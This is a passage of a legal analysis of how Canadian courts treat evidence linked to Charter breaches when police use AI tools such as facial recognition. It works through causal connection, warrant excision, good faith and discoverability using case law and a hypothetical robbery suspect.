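A causal connection can also be too weak to link evidence to a breach. In *R. v. Goldhart* (1996), police unlawfully searched a converted schoolhouse and found a marijuana crop. One of the men they arrested there pleaded guilty and testified against Goldhart. The search had led the police to this witness, but the Supreme Court held that his testimony was too remote from the search because he had decided for himself to testify.

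Delay does not necessarily break the link between a breach and later evidence. In *R. v. Wittwer* (2008), police had taken two statements from a man in breach of his right to counsel. Five months later, a different officer told him of his rights and questioned him again, and he revealed nothing until the officer confronted him with one of the earlier statements. The Supreme Court excluded the new statement because the police had "intentionally and explicitly bridged" the gap. A detective who confronts a suspect with the result of an unlawful facial recognition search would be doing much the same thing.

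The kind of connection between the breach and the evidence still matters once the threshold is met. In *R. v. Yaghoubi-Araghi* (2025), excerpted in Revue de droit criminel's *Une Cour d'appel doit déférence à la conclusion d'un juge d'instance* (2025), officers told a man of his right to a lawyer six to ten minutes late and found a handgun and drugs in a lawful search. Ontario's appeal court held that the breach had less impact on him because it had no causal connection to the evidence.

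### Arrests and searches that depend on an earlier breach

An unlawful search often matters most because of what the police do next. In 2017, an officer near Banff, Alberta, stopped George Zacharias's truck for a burnt-out light and illegally tinted windows. The officer became suspicious, detained him without adequate grounds and called for a sniffer dog. After the dog indicated drugs, the officer arrested Zacharias, and the police found 101.5 pounds of cannabis. They arrested him twice more that evening and held him for about six hours.

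By the time *R. v. Zacharias* (2023) reached the Supreme Court of Canada, everyone agreed that the detention and the dog search had breached the Charter. The dispute was over the arrests that followed. Justices Rowe and O'Bonsawin held that police cannot use unlawfully obtained evidence to justify an arrest without a warrant. Gorman (2023), in *A Review of Decisions Rendered by the Supreme Court of Canada*, quotes their instruction that a court "must excise this evidence from the factual matrix" before deciding whether the police had reasonable grounds. If the remaining facts do not provide those grounds, the arrest is a further breach, which the two judges called "consequential" because only the earlier breach made it unlawful.

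Justice Côté disagreed. She thought the legality of an arrest depends on the facts the officer had, and that a judge should not change those facts afterwards because of how the police obtained them. She also feared that counting every later step against the police would make exclusion almost automatic, since any discovery of crime leads to more investigation. Justices Martin and Kasirer, dissenting, accepted consequential breaches and wanted to give them more weight. York University's *Making Sense of Consequential Charter Breaches After R v Zacharias* (2024) therefore counts four of the five judges in favour of the rule. But no single set of reasons had a majority, and the court admitted the cannabis by three votes to two.

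The disagreement matters in practice for AI leads, because a detective who receives a name from a face search will seldom know how the photograph got into the gallery. On Justice Côté's approach, an arrest based on that name could be lawful if the facts seemed sufficient to the detective. For the other four judges, an unlawfully obtained photograph would invalidate the grounds for arrest, however honest the detective was. The four judges' rule is better for a police force that works through databases, because otherwise one officer could collect material unlawfully and another could lawfully act on it.

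### From a photograph to a jacket

Suppose an officer with no warrant and no suspicion climbs into Roy's fenced back yard and photographs him. The force adds the picture and the address to its gallery. Six weeks later someone robs a pharmacy, and a camera records a bearded man in a green jacket with a torn pocket. An analyst uses a program to compare a still from the video with the gallery. The program returns thirty candidates, and the analyst picks Roy's picture, which is ranked eleventh. A detective works out Roy's name from the address and swears a warrant application. Officers search his home and seize a green jacket with a torn pocket, which the Crown tenders at trial.

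The yard matters because Roy has a breach to rely on when the officer intrudes on the private space around a home. On the trial judge's reasoning in Kawall, a picture taken in a public parking lot might breach nothing, and there would then be no breach to link to the evidence.

The link then holds at every step. The program could return Roy's picture only because the officer had taken it. The detective got the name from the picture and the warrant from the name, and the warrant led officers to Roy's closet. The six weeks weaken any connection in time, but the causal connection is strong enough on its own. The analyst's judgement does not break it, because the analyst chose from a list that included Roy only because of the trespass.

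The quality of the match is irrelevant to the threshold inquiry, so a judge should not consider at that stage whether the match is impressive or absurd. If the program had ranked Roy first with a very high score, the jacket would be just as closely connected to the yard.

### What would break the chain

An independent witness might have given the police a lawful route to the same house. That would be the case if the pharmacist went to school with Roy, recognised him during the robbery and told the police that night, and the detective put this in the warrant application. But if she had never seen Roy before the robbery and identified him only after the police showed her the yard photograph, her identification would also come from the breach.

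Evidence may still be linked to a breach even when police had an independent source for it. In a 1993 case also called *R. v. Grant*, unrelated to the 2009 decision, police inspected the outside of a house without a warrant before they got one to search inside. The Supreme Court found that the warrant was valid even without what they had seen. It still treated the evidence from inside as obtained in a manner that breached the Charter, because the earlier inspections were an integral part of the investigation, but it admitted the evidence. So Roy's lawyer could argue that the jacket remains connected to the trespass even though the pharmacist's word supports the warrant. The argument would be stronger if the face search had shaped the investigation from the start than if the analyst ran it as an afterthought.

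The police can also make what courts call a fresh start, which cuts the link between the breach and later evidence or makes it remote. In Beaver, Calgary police detained two men, Beaver and Lambert, for about two hours under a "Medical Examiners Act" that did not exist, then arrested both for murder on proper grounds. Lambert's detective told him they would start from the very beginning, repeated that he was under arrest for murder, cautioned him and arranged another call to a lawyer. Lambert confessed about twelve hours after the breaches, and the court found no sufficient link. Beaver's detective told him that his caution was no different from the one he had heard during the unlawful detention. That remark tied Beaver's confession to the breach, although the court still admitted the confession.

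In its *James Andrew Beaver v The Queen Factum* (2022), the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) urged the court to reject the idea altogether, arguing that it invited judges to "launder police misconduct". The majority kept it but corrected the trial judge for saying that later good conduct had "cured" the breaches. The breach still happened, and the judge has to decide only whether it remains connected to the evidence.

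The majority said that these principles apply to every form of evidence, but most of the signs it listed, such as a caution, a call to a lawyer or informed consent, assume that the police are dealing with a suspect face to face, so they are hard to apply to a database search. Deleting Roy's picture and running the search again would do little if the detective already knew whose house to watch. A convincing fresh start would probably need different investigators, working from the original video without access to the match and identifying Roy some other way. Informed consent might also be enough. In *R. v. Simon* (2008), Ontario's appeal court found a fresh start where a man agreed in writing to give a saliva sample after the police told him that he could refuse, that they could use the sample against him and that he could discuss it with a lawyer first.

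### Striking the match from the warrant application

Having a warrant does not exempt the police from this analysis. In *R. v. Garofoli* (1990), a wiretap case, the Supreme Court settled how a trial judge reviews an authorisation granted by another judge. The trial judge does not decide the application again. The test from *R. v. Araujo* (2000), as given in a ruling on the Nova Scotia Courts website, is whether the first judge had reliable and reasonably believable evidence on which the authorisation "could have issued". The word "could" favours the Crown, because a trial judge who doubts that the warrant was wise may still have to uphold it.

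The judge first strikes everything in the warrant application that came from the breach. In Roy's case that means the yard photograph, the candidate list, the analyst's selection, Roy's name and address, and anything the police learned by watching the house afterwards. The judge also removes false statements. Under Araujo, the Crown may repair minor errors made in good faith by calling evidence the police had when they applied, which is called amplification. The Crown cannot use amplification to put back what the police obtained unlawfully.

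The judge then reads what is left of the application, which for Roy is a robbery, a video of a bearded man and a description of a jacket, with nothing connecting them to his house. No judge could have granted a warrant on that evidence. The search of his home therefore counts as a warrantless search and a second breach of section 8, this time in a place where people have a very strong claim to privacy. If the application had included the pharmacist's statement, the judge would probably uphold the warrant.

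A real case followed almost the same sequence. In *R. v. West* (2020), decided by the Court of Appeal for Ontario, the messaging service Kik had reported an illegal image on one of its accounts, along with two internet addresses. An officer applied for an order making the internet provider identify the subscriber. He swore only that he had grounds to suspect an offence, but the law required grounds to believe, so the order was invalid. The police used the name and home address it produced to get a search warrant, and they found 19,687 files of child sexual abuse material on five devices. Once the court removed the name and address, the police had no place to search. The court excluded all the evidence and acquitted West.

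The files in West were reliable and decisive, and the subscriber's name was correct. The warrant still failed, because a fact that the judge has to excise cannot support a warrant, even if it is accurate. For the same reason, police cannot save a tainted match by proving that their software is accurate.

### What the police must tell the judge

Excision removes information the police should not have had, while the duty of full and frank disclosure covers information they had but left out. Police normally apply for a warrant without the suspect present, so they must also give the judge the facts that hurt their case. In *R. v. Morelli* (2010), police in Saskatchewan obtained a warrant for a man's computer after a technician reported suspicious links in his browser. Their application left out innocent details, including that the man's young daughter was fully dressed when the technician saw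 her. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *R. v. Morelli* quotes the majority's warning that police must not "pick and choose" among the facts. After correcting the application, the majority found too little left to support the warrant and excluded the evidence.

An officer who writes that "facial recognition identified the suspect as Roy" has picked and chosen in this way. The judge needs to know that the program returned thirty names, that Roy's was eleventh, and that a person chose him, and on what basis. The application should also include any vendor warning that a result is only an investigative lead, and anything that points away from Roy, such as a higher-ranked candidate who lives beside the pharmacy. A judge who later learns that these facts were omitted adds them back and asks whether the corrected application could still support the warrant.

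Kik's report on West had included a similar warning that the company had not verified the information, but the officer left it out of his applications. The court did not have to decide whether that omission was fatal to the applications, but it mentioned the warning when it rejected the Crown's argument that the police could have obtained the subscriber's name lawfully. This suggests that judges will not treat a vendor's disclaimer as boilerplate.

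Deliberate concealment may also allow a judge to quash a warrant that has sufficient grounds. Ontario's appeal court recognised this power in *R. v. Paryniuk* (2017) for conduct that subverts the process of getting a warrant. In another ruling that Nova Scotia Courts published, an accused named Payne asked the judge to quash several authorisations even if their grounds were sufficient, arguing that the officer had deliberately removed necessary information. The Crown replied that the officer had drafted badly but not in bad faith. The power could reasonably apply to an officer who knows that a match is weak and hides its rank.

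### Transcripts, summaries and new analysis

Software often creates the tendered evidence after the breach is over. If the police unlawfully record a conversation on Monday and a program transcribes it on Thursday, the transcript is a copy of Monday's recording. It is admitted or excluded along with the recording, as is any summary a language model writes from the transcript. Calling the summary a new document, or having a civilian employee make it, should not help the Crown, because all of its evidentiary value comes from the unlawful recording.

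A defence lawyer should also check whether the summary was copied into other documents. If an officer pasted it into a warrant application, the judge has to strike it from the application. The Department of Justice Canada notes that courts start with the evidence closest to the breach and work outwards, and may exclude more distant evidence if admitting it would have the same effect as admitting the closest item. A summary that repeats an excluded recording almost word for word is a clear case for exclusion.

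If the police hold the data lawfully, the accused needs a separate breach. Using a program to sort bank records seized under a valid warrant, for the fraud named in that warrant, does not become a breach merely because the program works faster than an accountant. A breach may arise if the police use the same data for another purpose. In *R. v. Jones* (2011), police with a warrant to search a computer for evidence of fraud found child sexual abuse images and then searched the video files for more. Ontario's appeal court held that this further search went beyond the warrant, though it admitted the evidence. Police who use a model to search a fraud suspect's messages for signs of drug dealing may also exceed their warrant. What the model finds would then be connected to the new search, while the original seizure would remain lawful.

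### Galleries and training data collected unlawfully

The hardest case is one in which the police search lawfully but use a system built on material that someone collected or kept unlawfully. No reported Canadian decision appears to settle how courts should treat the resulting evidence, so lawyers will have to argue from older cases about fingerprints and bodily samples.

Some of those cases favour the Crown. In *R. v. Dore* (2002), Ontario police kept a man's fingerprints after a charge that did not end in conviction, and later used them to connect him to another crime. The appeal court accepted that section 8 can limit how long the police keep an unconvicted person's prints, but found no breach, largely because the man had never asked them to destroy his. In *R. v. Arp* (1998), the Supreme Court let police use hair that a man had given them in an earlier murder investigation, since he had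 consented without setting limits.

In *R. v. Borden* (1994), by contrast, the Supreme Court excluded the evidence. Police had arrested a man for one sexual assault and obtained a blood sample from him without telling him that they mainly wanted it to investigate another. The Court held that his consent did not cover the second use.

The closest analogy to a tainted gallery is an English case, *Attorney General's Reference (No. 3 of 1999)*. A man gave a DNA sample after an arrest for burglary, and a jury acquitted him. A statute required the police to destroy the sample, but his profile stayed on the national database, where it matched evidence from a rape. Police arrested him and took a new sample, which also matched. The House of Lords held that the breach of the statute did not automatically make the evidence inadmissible and left the decision to the trial judge.

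On one reading of these cases, a lawful search breaks the link. The unlawful collection happened long ago, perhaps in another department, and the officer who ran the search did nothing wrong. The Crown would add that the tendered evidence is the jacket or the new DNA sample, several steps away from the gallery. This reasoning is weak where the unlawful item is the accused's own picture, because each search uses that picture again and there would have been no match without it. Roy's case involves a gallery with one unlawfully taken photograph, but it should make no difference if the force had taken ten thousand others the same way. The English ruling also helps the Crown less than it seems to. It rejected automatic exclusion, but section 24(2) does not impose that either, so a Canadian judge can find the link and still admit the evidence.

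When police search a commercial gallery such as Clearview AI's, the accused cannot rely on the unlawful collection of the images as the Charter breach, because the company broke privacy statutes and not the Charter. This is true even of a picture that the company should have deleted under the British Columbia order described in Carters' *B.C. Court of Appeal Upholds Privacy Order Against Clearview AI* (2026). But if the police search itself breached section 8, the match would be directly linked to that breach.

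Training data is less closely connected to the evidence. A face-matching model learns from millions of pictures how to tell faces apart, then compares pictures that may never have been in the training set. Suppose a police force trained its own model on mugshots it should have destroyed. If Roy's picture was not among them, the training breached none of his own rights. If it was, the match would almost certainly have been the same without it. Most judges would call the connection between the breach and the match remote.

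Roy's lawyer could answer that courts do not require a causal link, and that when a police force builds its tools on unlawful files, every investigation that uses those tools involves illegality. That is a serious complaint about the force, but the evidence still needs a contextual link to a breach of Roy's rights, and most accused people will be unable to show such a link.

Training a model on unlawfully obtained data about the accused can link the model's output to the breach. Suppose the police unlawfully intercept forty of Roy's phone calls, use them to train a program to recognise his voice, and then run it on a lawfully recorded ransom demand. The Crown can play the ransom recording to the jury because it is untainted by the breach. But the program's finding that Roy is the caller derives directly from the intercepted calls, so a judge should treat it as obtained through the breach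 even if the police have since deleted the calls.

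## How serious the breach was and what it did to the accused

Once a judge has found a breach and linked the evidence to it, the judge applies the Grant test. The first line of inquiry is how badly the police behaved, and the second is how much their behaviour harmed the interests that the right protects. The two can differ greatly in one case. The officer who climbed into Roy's yard had no excuse, but the photograph alone may have done Roy little harm until the police used it to get into his house. The Department of Justice Canada guide notes that, according to the Supreme Court, "it is the sum, and not the average" of the two that guides the judge, so a small impact does not cancel out grave misconduct.

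### How judges rank police conduct

Under the first line of inquiry, a judge asks whether using the evidence would suggest that the courts condone what the police did. Minor breaches are technical or inadvertent. For example, an analyst who misreads the date on a warrant and runs a face search an hour after the warrant expires has probably committed a minor breach.

*R. v. Harrison* (2009), which the Supreme Court decided alongside *Grant*, is at the other extreme. An Ontario officer began to stop a rented vehicle for having no front licence plate, realised that it came from Alberta, where vehicles do not need one, and went ahead with the stop anyway. He searched the vehicle and found 35 kilograms of cocaine, which the court excluded. *The Future of Exclusion of Evidence after Grant and Bjelland* (2009), an editorial in the Criminal Law Quarterly, points out that the officer's misleading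 testimony in court later made the violation worse.

Most cases fall between these two. In *R. v. Taylor* (2014), an injured driver under arrest asked to call his lawyer, and Alberta police took him to hospital without arranging the call. The court excluded his blood test results because the police had fallen far short of the standard courts expect of them, though nobody had wilfully defied the Charter.

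Urgency can make a breach less serious, and so can having reasonable grounds for a search but no warrant, while a false claim of urgency makes it more serious. In *R. v. Paterson* (2017), police in British Columbia went to a man's apartment after a woman in distress called 911. They smelled marijuana, and he admitted to having a few joint butts. They followed him inside without a warrant to seize them, although they did not plan to charge him, and then saw a gun and drugs. The Supreme Court found no emergency to justify the entry, excluded the evidence and acquitted him. Police will seldom be able to claim urgency for a face search they run days after a robbery.

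### Good faith

Officers can mean well and still not act in good faith. In *R. v. Le* (2019), three Toronto officers walked into a townhouse's small back yard, where five young racialized men were talking, and began to question them. The officers had no warrant, no consent and no grounds to suspect anyone. When one of them asked Le about his bag, Le ran, and the police caught him with a gun, drugs and cash. The majority excluded all of it. It held that officers act in good faith only if they follow what they "subjectively, reasonably, and non-negligently believed to be the law", and that the absence of bad faith does not amount to good faith. An officer who breaks the law through carelessness therefore acts in neither good nor bad faith, and his lack of malice does not count in the Crown's favour.

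Courts have repeatedly said that ignorance of Charter standards does not count as good faith, because otherwise the least trained officers would have the widest powers. Wilful blindness, or suspecting a problem and choosing not to find out, does not count either. What an officer ought to know depends on the officer's job. In *R. v. Reeves* (2018), police took a shared home computer with the consent of the accused's partner. According to the Department of Justice Canada, the court expected a specialised cyber-crime unit to know that computers hold unusually private material and that one person cannot waive another's Charter rights. Courts could hold a police facial recognition unit to the same standard.

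Reasonable mistakes are harder to classify. *Charter violations not serious enough to outweigh societal interest* (Macnab, 2022) describes *R. v. Tim*, in which a Calgary officer at a traffic collision found a pill of gabapentin, a prescription drug, and arrested Sokha Tim because he wrongly believed it was a controlled substance. The searches that followed turned up a gun, ammunition and fentanyl. All seven judges agreed that a mistake about what the law forbids cannot provide reasonable grounds for an arrest, but six still admitted the evidence. Justice Brown dissented because he thought the officer's unreasonable ignorance of his own powers made the breach more serious.

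A mistake of law can therefore make an arrest unlawful and still count in the police's favour when the judge decides whether to exclude the evidence. Suppose an officer arrests a woman based on a face match. If she is the wrong woman, he has made a mistake of fact, and the arrest could still be lawful if he had reasonable grounds for it. But if he believed that any match, however weak, gives the police power to arrest, he made a mistake of law, and under Tim he cannot rely on it to justify the arrest. For the mistake to count in the police's favour, he would have to argue that a careful officer might have believed the same thing, which is harder if the software displayed a warning to the contrary.

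### Choices about AI tools

An individual analyst usually has no say in which software the force buys or how the force sets it up. Those decisions still matter under the first line, which examines the conduct of the state and not only that of the analyst. In *R. v. G.T.D.* (2018), an Edmonton officer arrested a man who then asked for a lawyer. The officer went on reading the force's standard caution, which ended by asking whether the man wished to say anything, and the man made a statement. The Supreme Court excluded it, agreeing with a dissenting opinion from Alberta's appeal court. The officer had only followed a faulty script, and the Department of Justice Canada cites the case for the principle that ill-conceived standard procedures can make a breach more serious.

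By analogy, a force that connects a program to its mugshots without assessing it for privacy or accuracy has given every analyst a faulty script. If nobody had considered whether the searches were lawful, the force would struggle to show that its belief in their lawfulness was not negligent. How much each missing assessment helps the accused depends on the breach. The missing privacy assessment bears directly on an intrusive search, while the missing accuracy test concerns a different failing. If the breach is a detention based on a bad match, the lack of accuracy testing is much more relevant. The Ontario appeal court's insistence on counting the strip search in the computer case would help an accused who wants the judge to consider both failings.

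An officer who has read a vendor's warning that a result is only an investigative lead, but treats it as an identification, looks reckless or wilfully blind. The courts have settled that wilful blindness is inconsistent with good faith, but applying that rule to a software warning is an argument by analogy. A force that breaks its own AI policy is in a similar position, because the policy is evidence that the force knew of the danger and had chosen a safeguard. If the trial judge in Kawall had found a search, the officer's contravention of the street-check regulation would have counted against the Crown for the same reason.

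Relying on a regulator's guidance should help the police somewhat. Courts have treated breaches as less than flagrant when officers relied on a statute that appeared to authorise the search, and a force that followed a privacy commissioner's advice can make a similar argument. But guidance is not law, and it may include warnings. A force that relied on the Ontario commissioner's 2024 document, for example, knew that the lawfulness of its searches was unsettled. A force that adopted the recommended safeguards is in a much better position than one that cites the guidance only because it did not forbid the practice.

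Existing rulings deal more directly with concealment. Harrison shows that misleading testimony makes a breach more serious, and in Morelli the Supreme Court excluded evidence after police left awkward facts out of a warrant application. Writing that "investigators identified the suspect" to keep a face search out of the file would be similar conduct. The problem is real, since the federal privacy commissioner reported in 2021 that the RCMP had at first wrongly told his office that it was not using Clearview.

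A police force may also blame the vendor, saying that the contract kept the error rates or the sources of the gallery confidential. This argument should fail because the force chose to sign a contract that kept it from knowing how its tool works. A force that asked for test results and received false ones may have acted reasonably, at least until it had reason to doubt them. Both positions rest on general statements about negligence, because the main rulings on good faith concern what officers themselves knew, not what a supplier withheld from them.

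### Patterns of breaches

Evidence that a breach belongs to a pattern of abuse generally supports exclusion, and software tends to repeat the same fault. An officer who wrongly opens a truck door affects one driver, but if a police force sets its program to search a gallery it should have purged, every search repeats the fault. That should count for more than one analyst's mistake, even though no single search looks serious.

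A pattern of breaches is difficult to prove. The 2009 editorial mentions that an accused may sometimes apply for an officer's disciplinary records, and the equivalent for software would be search logs, internal audits and complaints. A police force that kept no logs should not benefit from their absence, but the accused still bears the burden of showing a pattern.

Under Le, evidence of racial profiling bears directly on how serious the police conduct was and whether the police acted in good faith. A police force that knew its facial recognition program made more errors with dark-skinned faces and kept arresting people on its matches could hardly claim good faith, even though the program's errors are not the same as profiling by an officer. Appeal courts sometimes overturn findings of racial bias. *Errors of law* (Freeman, 2026) reported in November that an Ontario appeal court had ordered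 a new trial for a Brampton man because the lower court was wrong to exclude a loaded gun found in his car. The lower court had attributed the search and arrest partly to "racial bias". The trial record in Kawall contained no evidence that the technology was biased.

### Does novelty excuse the police?

The Crown's best argument for many AI searches will be that the law was unsettled at the time, and it has good precedents. In *R. v. Vu* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a warrant to search a home did not by itself cover the computers inside, and in *R. v. Fearon* (2014), it set new limits on searching a phone during an arrest. It admitted the evidence both times because the police had reasonably followed the law as it then stood. It also admitted the evidence in *Spencer*. In *Grant*, the Court said that courts expect police to know the law, but not to reflect on conflicting precedents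 as judges do.

In Singer, the latest example, the police seem to have reasonably misunderstood the law. Mach (2026) explains in *SCC rules RCMP authorized to approach car in driveway* that courts had disagreed for 30 years about how far police may go in approaching a home. The first police force to search a gallery of faces without a warrant could argue that it had even less legal guidance than the officers in the driveway.

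Defence counsel can reply that those officers had to decide on the spot, while a force that buys software has months, a budget and its own lawyers. If it is unsure whether it needs a warrant, it can apply for a general warrant. The Department of Justice Canada also notes that the leniency for legal grey areas is not meant to encourage warrantless searches. Most grey-area cases involved conflicting rulings, so officers could point to a judge who had taken their view. A force that adopts a tool on which no court has ruled has no such ruling to rely on and is taking a risk with other people's privacy.

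Separating doubt about the law from doubt about the tool makes the argument easier to resolve. In 2020, only a court could have settled whether comparing a street photograph with mugshots was a search, and police who guessed wrong in good faith deserve some leniency. But they could have checked how often the program made mistakes and where its pictures came from. A new tool needs more testing than an old one, so the program's novelty is a poor excuse for not knowing.

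Any leniency ends once a court has clarified that police lack a power, because they can hardly claim good faith if they use it again, even if the ruling was against another force. After Spencer, for example, police could no longer assume they could get an internet subscriber's name just by asking. The first accused to prove that facial recognition searches breach section 8 may therefore fail to get the evidence excluded, while the next one benefits from the ruling. A privacy commissioner's finding against a tool would also weaken a claim that police were surprised by a breach.

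### What the breach did to the accused

The second line of inquiry in Grant is how seriously the breach affected the accused. The effect can range from "fleeting and technical" to "profoundly intrusive". The judge identifies the interests that the right protects and then asks how far the breach damaged them. Section 8 mainly protects privacy and dignity, section 9 protects liberty, and the right to counsel protects the choice whether to speak to the police. An intrusion on a person's body is worse than one on their home, which is worse than one on their office.

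The judge assesses how intrusive the search was, not how private the recovered item is. A gun or a jacket reveals nothing intimate, but police may have had to search a bedroom to find it. When police find evidence through an AI lead, the judge should therefore consider what the search of the data exposed, even if the evidence offered at trial is an ordinary object.

The appeal judges in *R. v. Bhatti* (2025) disagreed about this. Law Times' *Ontario Court of Appeal orders new trial in firearm possession acquittals* describes how gunmen killed Ali Bhatti's fiancée in their driveway. Bhatti was not a suspect in her death, but police thought his phone might help them find the killers, so they got a general warrant to detain him and take it. According to Mondaq, the warrant let them seize other devices only to work out which one had the right number, and barred further analysis of the rest without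 another judge's permission. Police stopped his rented car, found three phones, then removed a panel inside the door and found two loaded handguns. The trial judge excluded the guns.

A majority of the appeal court thought the police had complied with the warrant and that, even if they had not, the impact on the accused was minor, since looking inside the door of a car on a public road exposed nothing personal. The dissenting judge gave weight to the plan to examine all three phones, because nobody can undo an invasion of privacy once the police have seen the data. Under the majority's approach, an AI search that leads to a gun might seem almost harmless, while under the dissent's, the judge would consider what else the software was going to read.

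The Supreme Court of Canada heard Bhatti's appeal, *Ali Bhatti v. His Majesty the King*, on May 14, 2026 and reserved judgment. It seems not to have ruled by early December. One question is whether an appeal court should interfere with the first judge's section 24(2) analysis, so the ruling could affect how much deference trial judges get.

### A face, a trail of movements and a phone

A single face search against mugshots probably has a limited impact on privacy, since it takes seconds and involves no contact. The impact is greater if the search runs against photos from social media. If officers then stop the person in the street, the impact grows because the stop also interferes with liberty. In Le, the Supreme Court held that even a short detention can have a serious impact when nothing justified it.

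Continuous tracking is worse because it builds up a record of a person's movements. In *R. v. Wise* (1992), police hid a crude beeper in a murder suspect's car. The Supreme Court found a breach but admitted the evidence, partly because the device gave only a rough idea of where the car was. A court could not easily say the same of software that links licence-plate readers and street cameras, which can produce a precise record of a month's movements, including trips to a clinic or a mosque, even for dates before the police suspected anyone. Global News' *Constitutional privacy rules apply to phone location info* reports that the United States Supreme Court held six to three in June 2026 that people keep an expectation of privacy in Google's location history even if they opted into it. That ruling does not bind Canadian courts, but it supports an accused who argues that months of location data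 differ from a glimpse of a car on the road.

Searching a phone's full contents with AI is the most intrusive of these. In *Morelli*, the Supreme Court said it was hard to imagine a more invasive search than one of a personal computer, and a modern phone holds at least as much. It matters little whose phone the police search. In *R. v. Marakah* (2017), the police read a man's messages on his accomplice's phone, and the court held that sharing control of a conversation did not reduce the impact on him. In *R. v. Campbell* (2024), the police seized a drug dealer's phone and used it to pose as him in a text exchange with Campbell. The court accepted that Campbell had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the conversation, but ruled against him by six votes to three because the urgency of keeping fentanyl-laced heroin off the street justified acting without a warrant (Schmitz, 2024, *No Charter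 breach when police warrantlessly searched text messages in 'exigent circumstances'*). Since there was no breach, the court did not have to decide whether to exclude the evidence, but its finding about privacy helps anyone whose messages the police run through an AI model.

The Crown may argue that AI makes a phone search less intrusive. If a program reads 80,000 messages and shows a detective only the nine about a stolen car, no officer has read the owner's messages to her doctor. This argument is serious when the warrant limits the search and the software keeps to those limits, but weaker when the police had no authority to search at all. The program has still processed everything, and it can infer things about the owner's health or sexuality that a tired detective would miss. After such a search, the owner might also be more careful about what she writes.

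AI can also affect a suspect's choice to speak. Suppose the police deny a man his call to a lawyer, then show him a face match and ask him to explain it, and he says he was there but hit nobody. He lost legal advice when he most needed it, and that harm is just as serious if the match was correct. Courts generally exclude statements that police obtain in breach of the Charter, but not automatically.

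The identity of the accused can also affect the assessment. In Singer, the majority found no more than a moderate impact. Three of the dissenting judges called it severe, because police had entered a driveway on a First Nation reserve at night and over-policing has damaged Indigenous people's trust and dignity. An accused from a neighbourhood where police have concentrated their cameras could make a similar argument, though the dissenting judges' view did not win a majority.

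### Would the police have found it anyway?

Discoverability means the likelihood that the police would have obtained the evidence without the breach. Since Grant, it has been only one consideration, and it matters mainly to the second line of the Grant test. The more likely it is that police would have found a gun without the accused's unlawfully obtained statement, the less the breach affected his Charter-protected interests. If the judge cannot tell with any confidence what would have happened, discoverability has no effect.

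The availability of a warrant can also count against the police. In *R. v. Côté* (2011), officers unlawfully searched the home of a woman whose husband had been shot. The Supreme Court said that the impact on privacy is smaller if police had the grounds for a warrant and could have got one, but that failing to ask for one without a good reason makes their conduct more serious. If the Crown argues that a warrant was available, it will therefore have to explain why police didn't seek one.

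AI lets the Crown make a new version of this argument. Police can now search licence photographs, traffic cameras, seized phones and social media with little effort, so perhaps they would have found almost anyone eventually. In Roy's case, the Crown might say that if the officer had never photographed him in his yard, the program would have matched the pharmacy video to another picture of him.

The argument that police could have found Roy another way works only if the other route was lawful. Searching a commercial gallery of scraped images cannot show that they would have found him without a breach if that search would itself breach section 8. A route that required a warrant counts only if the police had grounds for one at the time. The Crown must also show that police would have found Roy, not merely that a powerful system could have. If a program returns thirty candidates, an analyst still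 has to choose, and without the yard photograph the analyst might have chosen someone else or given up. Law360 Canada's *Terms of warrant come into question in London, Ont., firearms case* reports that the appeal majority in Bhatti faulted the trial judge for finding that police would not have found the guns without the search he considered unlawful. But in that case the police had already stopped the car under a warrant, and the compartment was next to the driver's seat. Whether a search through millions of faces would have led police to Roy is far more speculative.

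The Crown can sometimes make a stronger case, because facial recognition software allows a test that ordinary police work does not. An expert can remove the unlawful photograph from the gallery and run the same version of the program on the same video. If Roy also has a lawful mugshot and it comes up second, the Crown has concrete evidence of discoverability. If he disappears from the list, its argument probably fails. The test does not show whether an analyst would have picked the mugshot, and it is useless if the force has since updated the program or kept no copy of the gallery as it was.

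Accepting the claim that AI makes most evidence discoverable anyway would also reward the police forces that collect the most data, because they could more easily argue that a given breach made no difference. Section 8 would then protect people less the more the police watched them. A judge should therefore ask for proof that the police had a particular lawful search available and would have run it.

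## How reliability counts in the final balance

The third line of inquiry is society's interest in a trial on the merits. The judge considers whether the trial is more likely to reach the truth with the evidence or without it. In Grant, the Supreme Court of Canada named three factors: the reliability of the evidence, its importance to the Crown's case and the seriousness of the alleged offence. Reliability usually helps the Crown, because most of what police find in a search is what it appears to be.

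### Accurate evidence and strong evidence

The Supreme Court of Canada explained what it means by reliability in *R. v. Fox* (2026). Saskatchewan police investigating cocaine trafficking had a judge's authorisation to record several people's calls. The authorisation required anyone listening live to stop once they reasonably believed that a lawyer was on the line. A civilian monitor kept listening for several minutes while Sharon Fox, a defence lawyer, spoke to a client. The Crown charged Fox with obstructing justice, alleging that she had warned the client about police searches and advised the client to remove or destroy evidence. It relied on the first two minutes and 25 seconds of the call, which lawyer-client privilege did not cover. The Crown eventually conceded that the monitor had breached section 8.

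Saskatchewan's appeal court had discounted the recording partly because it was not very strong proof of obstruction. The Supreme Court held that this was an error. Reliability concerns accuracy, and the judge or jury at trial decides how much accurate evidence proves.

The same distinction applies to software. If a licence-plate reader correctly records a suspect's car on a bridge forty minutes before a burglary, the reading is reliable, even though thousands of other cars crossed the same bridge. It would be unreliable if the software had mistaken a B for an 8.

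A facial recognition score is hard to classify as reliable or unreliable. The Crown might tender it only to show that a program rated two pictures as similar, and the score could be perfectly accurate on that point yet have almost no value as evidence. Defence counsel should argue that accuracy means how often the program is right that two pictures show the same person, since that is what the Crown wants the jury to believe.

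### When the breach makes the evidence worse

The majority in Grant was particularly concerned about breaches that undermine reliability, such as those that effectively compel a suspect to talk. People under pressure say untrue things, and admitting an untrue statement helps neither the accused nor the public. This is one reason courts generally exclude statements that police obtain by breaching the Charter. Physical evidence, such as a knife, is the same whether or not police had a warrant. The Department of Justice Canada notes that reliability problems with physical evidence are generally unrelated to the breach.

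Software can add to the pressure on a suspect. Suppose detectives refuse a tired nineteen-year-old his call to a lawyer and tell him that a computer has matched his face with certainty, when the program listed him among thirty candidates. He may decide that denial is pointless and confess to something he did not do. The breach has then made the confession less reliable, and the judge should count that in favour of exclusion.

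More often, an AI system's mistakes are unconnected to the breach. If police record a conversation unlawfully and a program transcribes it badly, the program would have made the same mistakes with a lawful recording. The Crown could argue that such mistakes are irrelevant to section 24(2) by analogy with Fox, where the court refused to consider the strength of the evidence partly because strength has "little to do with the effects of a Charter violation".

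The defence can answer that the majority in Grant also warned against admitting evidence of questionable reliability when it forms the whole case, and did not limit that warning to doubts the breach had created. This seems the better reading, because a judge assessing whether a trial would reach the truth can hardly ignore the risk that the evidence is wrong, whatever the cause. But unreliability that the police caused by breaching the Charter should weigh more heavily, because admitting the evidence would add to the harm.

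### Importance and seriousness

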